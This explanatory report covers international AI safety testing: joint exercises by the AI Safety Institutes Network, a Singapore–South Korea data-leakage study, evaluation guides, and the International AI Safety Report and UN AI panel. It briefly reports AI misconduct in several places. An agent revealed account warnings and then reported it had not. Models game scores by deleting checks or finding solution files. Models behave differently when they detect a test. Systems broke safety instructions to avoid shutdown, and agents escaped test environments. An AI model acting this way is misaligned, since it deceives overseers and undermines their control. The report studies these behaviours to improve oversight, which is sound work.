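Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They used two open-weight models and two public collections of practice puzzles, one with 40 puzzles and the other with 79. In each puzzle, the agent had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system or a file.

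To learn which settings affect a score, the institutes first ran both models with the same settings and ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of the agent's main tools, because the agent usually worked around it. The choice of puzzles mattered far more, since both models solved more than half of the easier collection but only about a tenth of the harder one.

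More randomness made one of the models worse and left the other unaffected. (The paper's analysis and its closing summary disagree about which model was which.)

Repeated attempts were important because, in the easier collection, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. Testers who tried each task only once would have got different sets of successes. Ten attempts reduced the uncertainty only slightly more than five did.

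Some of the puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger agent could probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still have understated the models' abilities, which is a dangerous error in a test of hacking skills.

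### Who did the work

Adan and colleagues went through the published reports and recorded what each member did.

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran models | Led; ran models | Led one strand; ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led; ran models | Led a cybersecurity part; ran models | Led one strand; ran models |
| United States | Led; ran models | Comments on cybersecurity only | Did not take part |
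| Japan | Not named | Helped to lead; ran models | Translation and review |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not named | Gave a cybersecurity test; review | New tasks; ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Translation and review | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Comments | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Translation and review | Translation and review |
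| Kenya | Not named | Review | New tasks; translation and review |

The report on the pilot says that other members gave input but doesn't name them.

The United States led the first test but did not take part in the third. It was still in the Network, however, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the July 2025 meeting where the Network published the agent test. The American institute also contributed indirectly, since the cybersecurity strand used software it had written. The US government was turning its AI Safety Institute into CAISI at the time, which may help explain the change in its role.

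The smaller members did a lot of work but had less control. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and Singapore ran them on its own system and provided the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues point out that Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little say over the judges. They argue that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead part of a test.

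That would cost more, and it isn't clear that every member wants it. Canada is rich, and the reports don't mention it running any models either. It may have preferred to contribute linguists. The reports may also leave out some of what the smaller members did. But Kenya would need its own access to repeat the test on a newer model whenever it liked. Nobody outvoted Kenya in this exercise, but the institute that wrote the scoring guide had more influence than the others over what counted as safe.

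### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

In the agent test, only one institute ran each of the main fraud and leakage tasks, so nobody could tell how far the results depended on that institute's setup. Singapore and South Korea followed up with a test that they each built separately. The Singapore AI Safety Institute first reported on it in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), and the full paper came out in June.

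*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks. Each institute designed half of them, and none involved an attacker. In one, an agent had to send a meeting summary to all attendees, including people from another company. The notes contained a reminder, meant only for the agent's own side, to consider suing that company.

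Three AI models did each task ten times in each institute's setup, for a total of 720 runs. The institutes agreed on the tasks, the scoring criteria and the AI judge, but each wrote its own software. Their setups differed in how the agent interacted with a simulated user and when a run was stopped for making no progress. People checked a tenth of the records.

This test also fixed a weakness of the earlier one by scoring correctness and safety separately. An agent that never sends the email can't leak anything in it, so the judge marked the related safety question "not applicable" instead of giving the agent credit. In the South Korean setup, one agent got this mark on 19% of the safety questions in one set of tasks.

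The scores for task completion and safety could be very far apart. In one task, a pushy customer wanted to know about a shop's suppliers. In Singapore's setup, two of the agents completed the whole task in every run but also broke at least one safety rule each time. In another task, an agent reminded itself not to tell a customer about the warnings on the customer's account. It then listed the warnings in its message and reported that it hadn't revealed them.

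The agents met most of the individual criteria but often made at least one mistake in a task. The share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe ranged from 17% to 58% in Singapore's setup and from 15% to 35% in South Korea's.

Baek and colleagues rightly conclude that results are hard to reproduce even when two institutes try to align their tests, but the averages mostly agreed. Each agent was compared on each institute's tasks, making six comparisons, and in five of them the two setups came within five percentage points of each other. In the sixth, the safest agent got 58% of Singapore's tasks fully right in Singapore's setup and 35% in South Korea's. It was almost perfectly safe in both, so nearly all of the difference came from how well it did the work.

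### Tests before release

The Network's tests appear to have used models already available to the public, so the results came too late to affect a release. The British and American institutes did test two models before release in late 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and called the findings preliminary because they had little time. Both companies had volunteered, and neither institute could have delayed a launch.

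Testing before release has become more common since then, but mostly through each government's own dealings with the companies. AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and CAISI has agreements with five developers. CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its findings. If that order still stands, outsiders would be unable to compare the two institutes' results.

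The joint tests show that institutes can carry out a shared plan without a treaty or a vote. Testers from nine members translated tasks, ran agents and published one long report. The mistakes they found are also a good reason to work together, since Singapore might not have noticed the problem with its maths score if it had tested alone.

The joint tests don't show that the institutes could jointly clear or block a release. None of them set a score at which a model would count as too dangerous, and Seah and colleagues say the results were not their main concern. When the US government put a hold on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acted alone. The AI Office can restrict a model in the EU, but its power comes from EU law and not from the Network.

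Even an agreed limit might not have been enough. Suppose Singapore and South Korea had both allowed only agents that got at least half of Singapore's tasks fully right. The safest agent would have passed in Singapore with 58% and failed in South Korea with 35%, although both governments used the same rule, tasks and judge.

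## A shared protocol for evaluating models

The Network finished its first guide to good testing in July 2026, a month after Singapore and South Korea published their mismatched results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a 20-page document for "third-party evaluators", meaning testers independent of the developer. It builds on a draft by the American institute, CAISI, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes.

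The guide covers the choices each tester should make and record when designing its own protocol. It is not quite a shared protocol, because it doesn't list tasks and settings that every institute must use. Two institutes could both follow it carefully and still get scores that nobody can compare, although a reader of their records could probably work out why.

The guide also covers only tests of what a model can do, scored by software or by another AI. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test that follows the guide could therefore show that Heron knows how to break into a bank's computers, but not how easily a criminal could get past Heron's safeguards or whether Heron would break in without being asked.

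### From the objective to the report

Testers begin by writing down why they are running a test and exactly what they want to measure. Otherwise, one institute testing Heron's hacking skills might measure the most that an expert criminal could get out of the model, while another measured what an ordinary user would get. Under the Network's guide, both would have to define the skill, state what their definition leaves out, and measure the skill's parts separately. For example, finding a flaw in a program is a different skill from exploiting it, and a combined score would hide the fact that a model was much better at one than the other.

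Testers then choose the tests. The Network advises them to survey the public ones, read some of the questions themselves, and check that the difficulty is right. A test on which every leading model scores above 95% can't distinguish between them. Human scores on the same tasks are also useful, because 10% may be a strong or weak result depending on how well experts do. The guide doesn't name any tests that all members should use, even though the choice of puzzles affected scores in the Network's agent test far more than most settings did.

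Automatic marking can distort the choice of tests. A computer can easily mark a multiple-choice question about chemistry but can't easily judge a plan for a laboratory experiment, so testers may end up measuring exam knowledge when they wanted to measure practical skill.

The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how testers mark them. The marking should always be the same, since otherwise a gap in scores may only show that one marker was stricter. The conditions for producing answers can vary with the purpose of the test. A tester comparing two models at their best may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one may confuse the other.

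Testers should record the temperature, how much reasoning the model does before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company is running it. The company matters because several may offer the same open-weight model, and some run a compressed version that is cheaper but less capable. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary between runs, for instance because of how the host groups requests.

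Testers usually try several prompts before they settle on one, and they should do this on different tasks from the ones they report results for. As a starting point, the guide suggests two to five tasks for exploring, 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjusting the prompt and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Using the same tasks for both adjustment and the final score is like letting a pupil practise on the exam questions, and the Network considers it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work.

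Institutes should try a few tasks first to catch faults before running the full test, label each version of their code, and keep complete records that include the exact version of the model. An institute that keeps only the final percentage may be unable to repeat its own test six months later, because the company may have updated the model without changing its name.

Scoring rules can change the result even when testers agree on every answer. A model with a one in five chance of solving each task will average 20% over three independent attempts, but it will score only about 10% if a task counts as solved when at least two attempts succeed. The guide lets testers choose the rule, but they have to pick one that fits their purpose and report it. If an AI judge marks the answers, they should also check a representative sample of its verdicts against human verdicts.

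Quality checks look for scores that are too high or too low. A model can score too high by searching for the answers online, deleting the checks that its program fails, or finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It can score too low if it refuses questions that its developer has taught it to avoid, or if the host is running a faulty copy. The Network recommends reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and comparing early results with the developer's published scores to investigate large differences. Comparing scores is sensible, but if testers look hardest for mistakes when their results differ from the developer's, their results will tend to shift toward the developer's.

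The guide has no chapter on reporting, although CAISI's draft has a section on it. Testers should give a margin of error, but how to interpret the results is out of scope. The Canadian institute fills part of this gap with *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute. The paper proposes that every report state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflict of interest. For example, a tester whose next contract depends on the developer would have to disclose that.

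Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that its draft needed to treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy isn't enough. Their criticism also applies to the Network's guide. A model that gets 80% of tasks right might always fail the same fifth of them, or it might fail any task one time in five. The average score is the same in both cases, but a hospital could plan around only the first kind of failure, by not using the model for those tasks.

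### What San Diego left open

The guide grew out of the San Diego workshops of December 2025. In February, the AI Security Institute published eight points of agreement from the workshops, and NIST called these points a "preliminary consensus". Most of the guide is detailed advice on five of the eight: clear objectives, transparent methods, test conditions that fit the purpose, quality checks, and valid results.

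The other three get little or no attention. The members had agreed that testers should report each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures. The last omission is surprising, because the Network had already run a joint test on languages and found large gaps in some of them.

The workshops also produced five open questions. None of them has a complete answer yet.

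| Open question, February 2026 | Position after July 2026 | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Should tests start from a theory of how harm could happen? | Testers should draw on such theories when a test measures the objective only indirectly | Partly |
| What should testers with little time or money do first? | The guide leaves this open; France's institute has published advice | No |
| What should testers share? | The guide suggests keeping some test questions private; Canada's institute proposes different levels of detail for different readers | Partly |
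| How flexible should report templates be? | The guide has no template; Canada's institute wants flexible ones | No |
| How should testers examine whole AI systems? | The guide covers models only; Singapore's institute has proposed a method | No |

The papers from individual institutes are useful advice, but the other members haven't adopted them as common rules. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* explains why a strong score in a public ranking doesn't show that a product is fit for use. The model may fail once a company connects it to its own data and filters, or in a long conversation.

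The EU's AI Office and the Commission's research centre published a paper in *Science* in February. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), it asks how tests can give meaningful information about risks without being too burdensome. Small institutes most need an answer, because one that can afford only a tenth of the recommended checks has to know which to prioritise. The Network also hasn't decided whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

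### When does a gap between two scores count?

Even if two institutes do everything the same way, they will usually report different scores, because each can test a model on only a limited number of tasks.

Suppose two institutes each draw a different random set of 100 tasks from the same pool of several thousand hacking tasks and give them to Heron. One reports a pass rate of 57%, and the other 47%. The first institute may simply have drawn easier tasks.

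The usual way to check is to work out a 95% margin for the difference. If the two pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and each institute ran *n* tasks, the margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

With 100 tasks each, the margin is about 14 points. The 10-point gap is smaller, so it may be due to chance. With 400 tasks each, the margin would be about 7 points, and the same gap would count as a real difference. Quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the margin because *n* is under a square root.

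The gap may be due to chance, but it could also be real. With 100 tasks each, the results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −4 to 24 points. A minister told that the difference is "not significant" could easily conclude that the institutes agree, when they may just have run too few tasks to tell.

ISED gives a similar example for a single score. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% range for its success on similar questions is 74% to 89%. Another model that scored 87 might be no better.

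Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would measure Heron's performance on those tasks more precisely, but an institute still wouldn't know whether it had happened to choose easy ones. More advanced statistics can separate the luck in Heron's attempts from the luck in the choice of tasks. In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST applied a method of this kind to 22 frontier models on three common tests, and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

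Institutes can save a lot of work by using the same tasks. Suppose both give Heron the same 100 tasks and get different results on only 14, with the first institute recording a pass on 12 of these and the second on the other two. The gap is again 10 points, but the margin of error is now only about 7, because neither institute could have had an easier set. With separate sets, each institute would need about 400 tasks to measure the gap this precisely, though they would also learn more about the rest of the pool.

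The Network advises setting some tasks aside for adjusting the prompt, which makes small tests even less precise. If two institutes each have 100 tasks and keep 25 for the final score, the margin of error when comparing their scores is about 28 points. Each would need 400 tasks to have 100 left for the final score. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an institute with a very large set of tasks could use a smaller share for adjustment.

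### How an unchanged model gets two scores

A gap can also be too large for chance and still reveal nothing about the model.

Suppose both institutes now run the same 400 tasks, and Heron works as an agent that takes one step at a time, such as typing a command or opening a file. It solves 188 of the tasks within 30 steps and another 40 in 31 to 60 steps. An institute that stops it after 30 steps will report a 47% success rate, while one that allows 60 will report 57%. Adding more tasks would not close the gap, because the institutes are measuring how much Heron can do within different step limits.

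An incomplete prompt can have the same effect. If one institute forgets to explain in the prompt how Heron should submit its answers, the scoring software might reject 40 correct solutions, and the score would again fall from 57% to 47%.

Such changes don't always matter. In the Network's agent test, changing the prompt lowered one model's average on the easier puzzles from 67.5% to 62%, but doubling the amount of text it could process hardly helped. A limit makes a difference only if it stops a model that would otherwise have succeeded. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest trying several limits on a comparable model beforehand, and setting the limit above the point where raising it stops producing more successes.

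This suggests that a common protocol should specify how to find the limit instead of fixing a number. A limit of 30 steps might be generous for this year's models but far too low for next year's, which may work productively for much longer.

Trying many prompts can create a gap in scores even when no prompt is better than the others. If an institute tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 tasks and reports the highest score, a model with a true pass rate of 47% would be expected to score about 56%. That figure assumes luck affects each prompt independently. The effect would usually be smaller when every prompt is tried on the same tasks, since some tasks are hard whatever the prompt, but it is still the reason to keep the final tasks separate from those used to choose a prompt.

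### From a common method to mutual recognition

If governments trusted each other's tests, Heron's developer could have it tested once and use the result in several countries. This would save the company money and spare small institutes from repeating work that a larger one had already done well.

Governments could accept each other's test results without accepting the decisions based on them. The EU's AI Office might accept a British measurement of Heron's hacking skills and still restrict the model because it considers that level too dangerous. This would be much easier to agree on than a shared approval, since each government would still set its own limits.

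Europe already has a possible starting point. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models, though the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe it as voluntary. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real-world conditions, and the Network's guide includes much the same criteria. A test that followed the guide might therefore be good evidence for EU regulators, although the guide doesn't commit members to accepting each other's results.

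Before countries could recognize each other's test results, testers would need to be accredited. An outside body would check each testing laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, as accreditation bodies already do for laboratories that test food or medical samples. Without accreditation, mutual recognition could make regulatory arbitrage worse, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient tester and every other country would have to accept the result.

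A developer could exploit honest testers too. Say a rule requires a model to pass at least half of 100 safety tasks, and Heron's true pass rate is 47%. Heron would pass a single tester's tasks by luck about 31% of the time. If the developer could go to five testers, each with its own set of tasks, and show only the best result, Heron's chance of passing would rise to about 84%. The remedy is to require testers to register each test in advance and publish every result. The guide's glossary describes registering experiments in advance as best practice, but none of the guide's steps requires it.

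The testers also need access to the version of the model that the company will sell, which most institutes currently get only with the company's permission. A government that relies on a foreign test would want to know that the company hadn't changed the model afterwards, so the certificate would have to identify the exact version and expire after a major update.

Secret test questions are harder to handle. If a tester sends them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could record them and train its next model on them. If the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses cryptographic and hardware methods to protect both sides. In principle, a locked-down computer could run the questions on the model and release only the score.

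NIST has started a small programme that tests outside developers' models on data the developers haven't seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that it begins with image analysis in fields such as quantum science. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) reports that the programme is voluntary and will grow in four phases, and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results. Image analysis is far from testing for dangerous skills, but a similar set-up could let several governments rely on the same secret test questions.

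Governments would also have to decide who sees the details of a result. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case. Under ISED's approach, the public would get a general account, trusted institutes would get more sensitive material, and the developer would get the full details of any weakness so that it could fix it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, because a detailed report on biological risks might help someone cause harm.

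Finally, the governments need a rule for when testers disagree. If two accredited testers report 57% and 47%, they could compare records, run each other's tasks, and ask a third tester to repeat the work if the gap remains. The governments also need to decide which result applies in the meantime. They could use the more worrying one, but then one careless laboratory can hold up a good product everywhere. They could instead let each country follow its own tester, but then countries stop accepting each other's results just when doing so matters most. Few governments would join unless they could refuse a foreign result in an emergency, so some version of the second rule seems likely.

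There is also some interest in China. At a standards forum during Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, participants agreed to explore ways to recognise each other's testing, according to *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. That is far from an agreement to recognise it, but test results are among the few things the two sides could exchange without agreeing on what AI is for.

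### Who else is writing standards?

The Network is one of several groups that want to set the method, and it has neither the most members nor the most legal force.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has 194 member states, including China and the United States. The ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) sets out requirements and test methods for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The ITU approved a more general framework in December 2025, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026). Its criteria include accuracy, reliability, security and how well a model interacts with users. They are meant partly to help companies choose products, so a model could do very well on most of them and still be dangerous if a criminal used it.

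Two other global bodies, ISO and IEC, write voluntary standards for industry and have a joint committee on AI. In 2025 they and the ITU convened a summit on AI standards in South Korea (ITU, 2025).

The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Tanner and colleagues report that its first standard had been approved by the summer of 2026. Once the Commission formally adopts such a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duties. Following the Network's guide gives a company no such presumption, so a company with limited time will probably read the European standard first.

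The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems in Geneva in July 2026. It called on organisations worldwide to pool their tests and testing capacity. The launch took place at the ITU's summit, so China seems to want to work through the UN agency as well as independently of it. Ten days later the Chinese government included rules and standards in a wider plan for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

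Even one government can take conflicting approaches to testing. NIST, which houses CAISI and so supports the Network's common methods, has also published a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all testing. A hospital may well learn more from a test designed around its own patients, but nobody will be able to compare its result with a bank's.

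Several methods can coexist without much harm while they are voluntary, and testers may learn which work best. Problems begin when different governments write incompatible methods into law. This may happen first with agents, since experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might split over standards for them. The Network, which doesn't include China, has made agents the focus of its next guidance.

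Institutes could reduce the damage by running a small set of common tasks under both methods. If Heron scored 60% under one and 45% under the other, and other models showed a similar gap, officials could roughly convert scores from one method to the other.

### What a common protocol can't fix

Institutes that share a testing method can all make the same error. The guide recommends testing software such as Inspect, from Britain, and Moonshot, from Singapore. If every institute used Inspect and it had a fault that cut off long answers, all ten members would report the same low score, and the matching results would seem to confirm it. Singapore found the fault in its first maths test only because its result differed from the others. Some institutes should therefore keep using their own software for at least a sample of the tasks.

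Tests also go out of date quickly. Once every leading model answers nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which model is the most capable or how fast models are improving. It may still be useful as a warning, since a high score on a test of weapons knowledge is worrying even if every model has one. But governments that had written a particular test into a treaty would need a quick way to replace it.

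Published questions are also a problem because they and their answers may appear in the enormous amounts of internet text that developers train models on. A company can also use them to generate thousands of similar questions for training. ISED therefore thinks testers have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce the problem substantially, although the proportion is still under debate. Testers can use the hidden questions to check whether a model has seen the published ones before. If it gets 85% of the published questions right but only 62% of equally hard hidden ones, it probably has.

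However, keeping the test questions secret makes the results harder for outsiders to verify. The members agreed that tests should in principle be repeatable, and nobody can repeat a test without the questions. Trusted institutes could share the questions privately, but a country outside the group would have to accept the results without checking them.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The Network advises testers to report any case where a model writes that it is being tested, and warns that a model may notice without mentioning it. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure this hidden awareness. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

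A standard protocol could make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested, because the model may have been trained on descriptions of the protocol. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work, but this makes the tests less uniform and their scores harder to compare. Detection may not matter much in a test of chemistry knowledge, but it matters a great deal in a test for misalignment, because a model that behaves well only during tests would get the same score as one that always behaves well.

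## Shared scientific assessments of AI risk

Most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and few ministers could interpret a table of test scores. Two international bodies read the research and summarise it for all governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). Neither can give orders to a company or a state. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

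### Who writes the Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead the work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), but governments do not nominate its writers. The countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

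A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes for comment to the advisers, senior scientists, campaign groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers use these comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They can therefore refuse if China's adviser, for example, asks them to delete a sentence.

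The procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. The writers should try to reach a consensus, but they can include dissenting views if they don't reach one. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone involved, including its chair.

### Who sits on the UN panel

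The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN.

An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 nominees in February 2026. The United States and China have two members each. In March the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

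The US government objected to the panel. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, an American official said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The official also complained that the selection of members wasn't transparent. The first objection is odd because the panel can't make rules, so governments cede no authority to it. But its findings could influence people who do make rules, which gives a government that distrusts the members some reason to worry.

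The panel's members wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The panel has yet to consult outside experts more widely, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. UN officials don't review or approve the findings. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point.

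The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military AI. The panel can therefore examine whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a dangerous virus, but not whether it would help an army make one.

### Why the climate panel works differently

The UN panel's best-known forerunner is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research on climate change. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes how the IPCC's member governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence. The governments go through each summary line by line.

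A government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But it can use the approval process to weaken sentences it dislikes. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more political.

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, six years of such growth would make the tasks more than a thousand times longer. An AI report produced on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

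Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed this. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed working rules either, so the panel has to write its own. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides the rules.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a possible compromise, an advisory council that would approve the UN report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The council could also have amended the text by the same majority. No single member could have blocked a finding, but two-thirds of the council could have changed one that the scientists thought was correct. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

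### Misuse

Both bodies found strong evidence that AI can help hackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported that the best models solved 83.1% of 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing a known software flaw, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

The same skill helps defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it began using advanced models to look for them, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Neither body could say whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

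The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice would succeed. The UN panel lists the size of this risk among the questions it can't yet answer with confidence.

The UN panel pays more attention to misuse that is already common. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

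### Loss of control

The two bodies give rather different impressions of this risk. In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. It also cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

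These findings are compatible, because a system can disobey its operators without being able to escape them permanently. But the February conclusion is less convincing now, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer that agents had escaped from test environments. People regained control, so these were not full losses of control, but they were much closer to one than a laboratory experiment is.

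### The state of evaluation

The two bodies largely agree on evaluation. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

The UN panel adds that many tests have become too easy. The best score on one set of PhD-level science questions rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

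The panel also found that AI companies design most safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft have to pass independent tests, but the panel concluded that assurance of AI safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

### Advice without recommendations

The UN panel makes no formal policy recommendations, partly by choice and partly because the General Assembly asked for a "non-prescriptive" report. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs defended the restriction, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Their concern is reasonable, because a government that dislikes a recommendation may attack the science behind it, and the United States was already suspicious of the panel.

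The panel doesn't always keep to this rule. It writes in its report that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively a recommendation. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, which may be true but is awkward coming from a UN panel.

Speaking for himself, Bengio has gone further and called for "a coordinated international and democratic approach", as quoted in the ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Governments may find it hard to separate his opinions from the panel's findings.

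The panel could usefully assess what a policy would probably achieve without recommending it. For example, it could assess whether compulsory testing catches dangerous models more often than voluntary testing does, and leave governments to decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The panel's planned brief on how well existing governance measures work could provide some of these assessments.

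### Is the UN panel independent?

Two days after the panel presented its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that outsiders can't check the panel's independence, though they don't doubt the members' integrity and say they have no evidence of capture.

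The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. Members have to disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but the report doesn't include their declarations. The omission matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

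Tucker and colleagues also wonder whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The UN says it doesn't approve the findings, which partly answers this concern. However, the General Assembly can decide in 2027 whether the panel continues, so panel members who want it to survive have a reason not to offend too many governments.

Another objection is that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This reliance is hard to avoid, since developers have the best access to their models. But the panel could state beside each important number who produced it and whether anyone else has checked it.

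The most convincing criticism is Tucker and colleagues' finding that the panel played down disagreements among scientists, even though recording them is part of its task. Suppose 30 members thought loss of control was a serious danger and ten thought it far-fetched. A minister would want to know about that split, but the phrase "broad consensus" would hide it. The panel could easily fix this by reporting how confident its members are in each main finding and why some dissent.

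### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN convened all 193 member states, and delegations from 163 took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. The Dialogue lets governments compare approaches, with companies, researchers and campaigners present, but it has no power to regulate.

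The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

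These priorities make sense for a government with no large AI company, because it can train doctors to use an American or Chinese model but can't change how the model behaves. The two aims overlap, since a country that trains its own testers becomes both more capable and safer. They compete when a government can't afford both a testing laboratory and computers for its universities.

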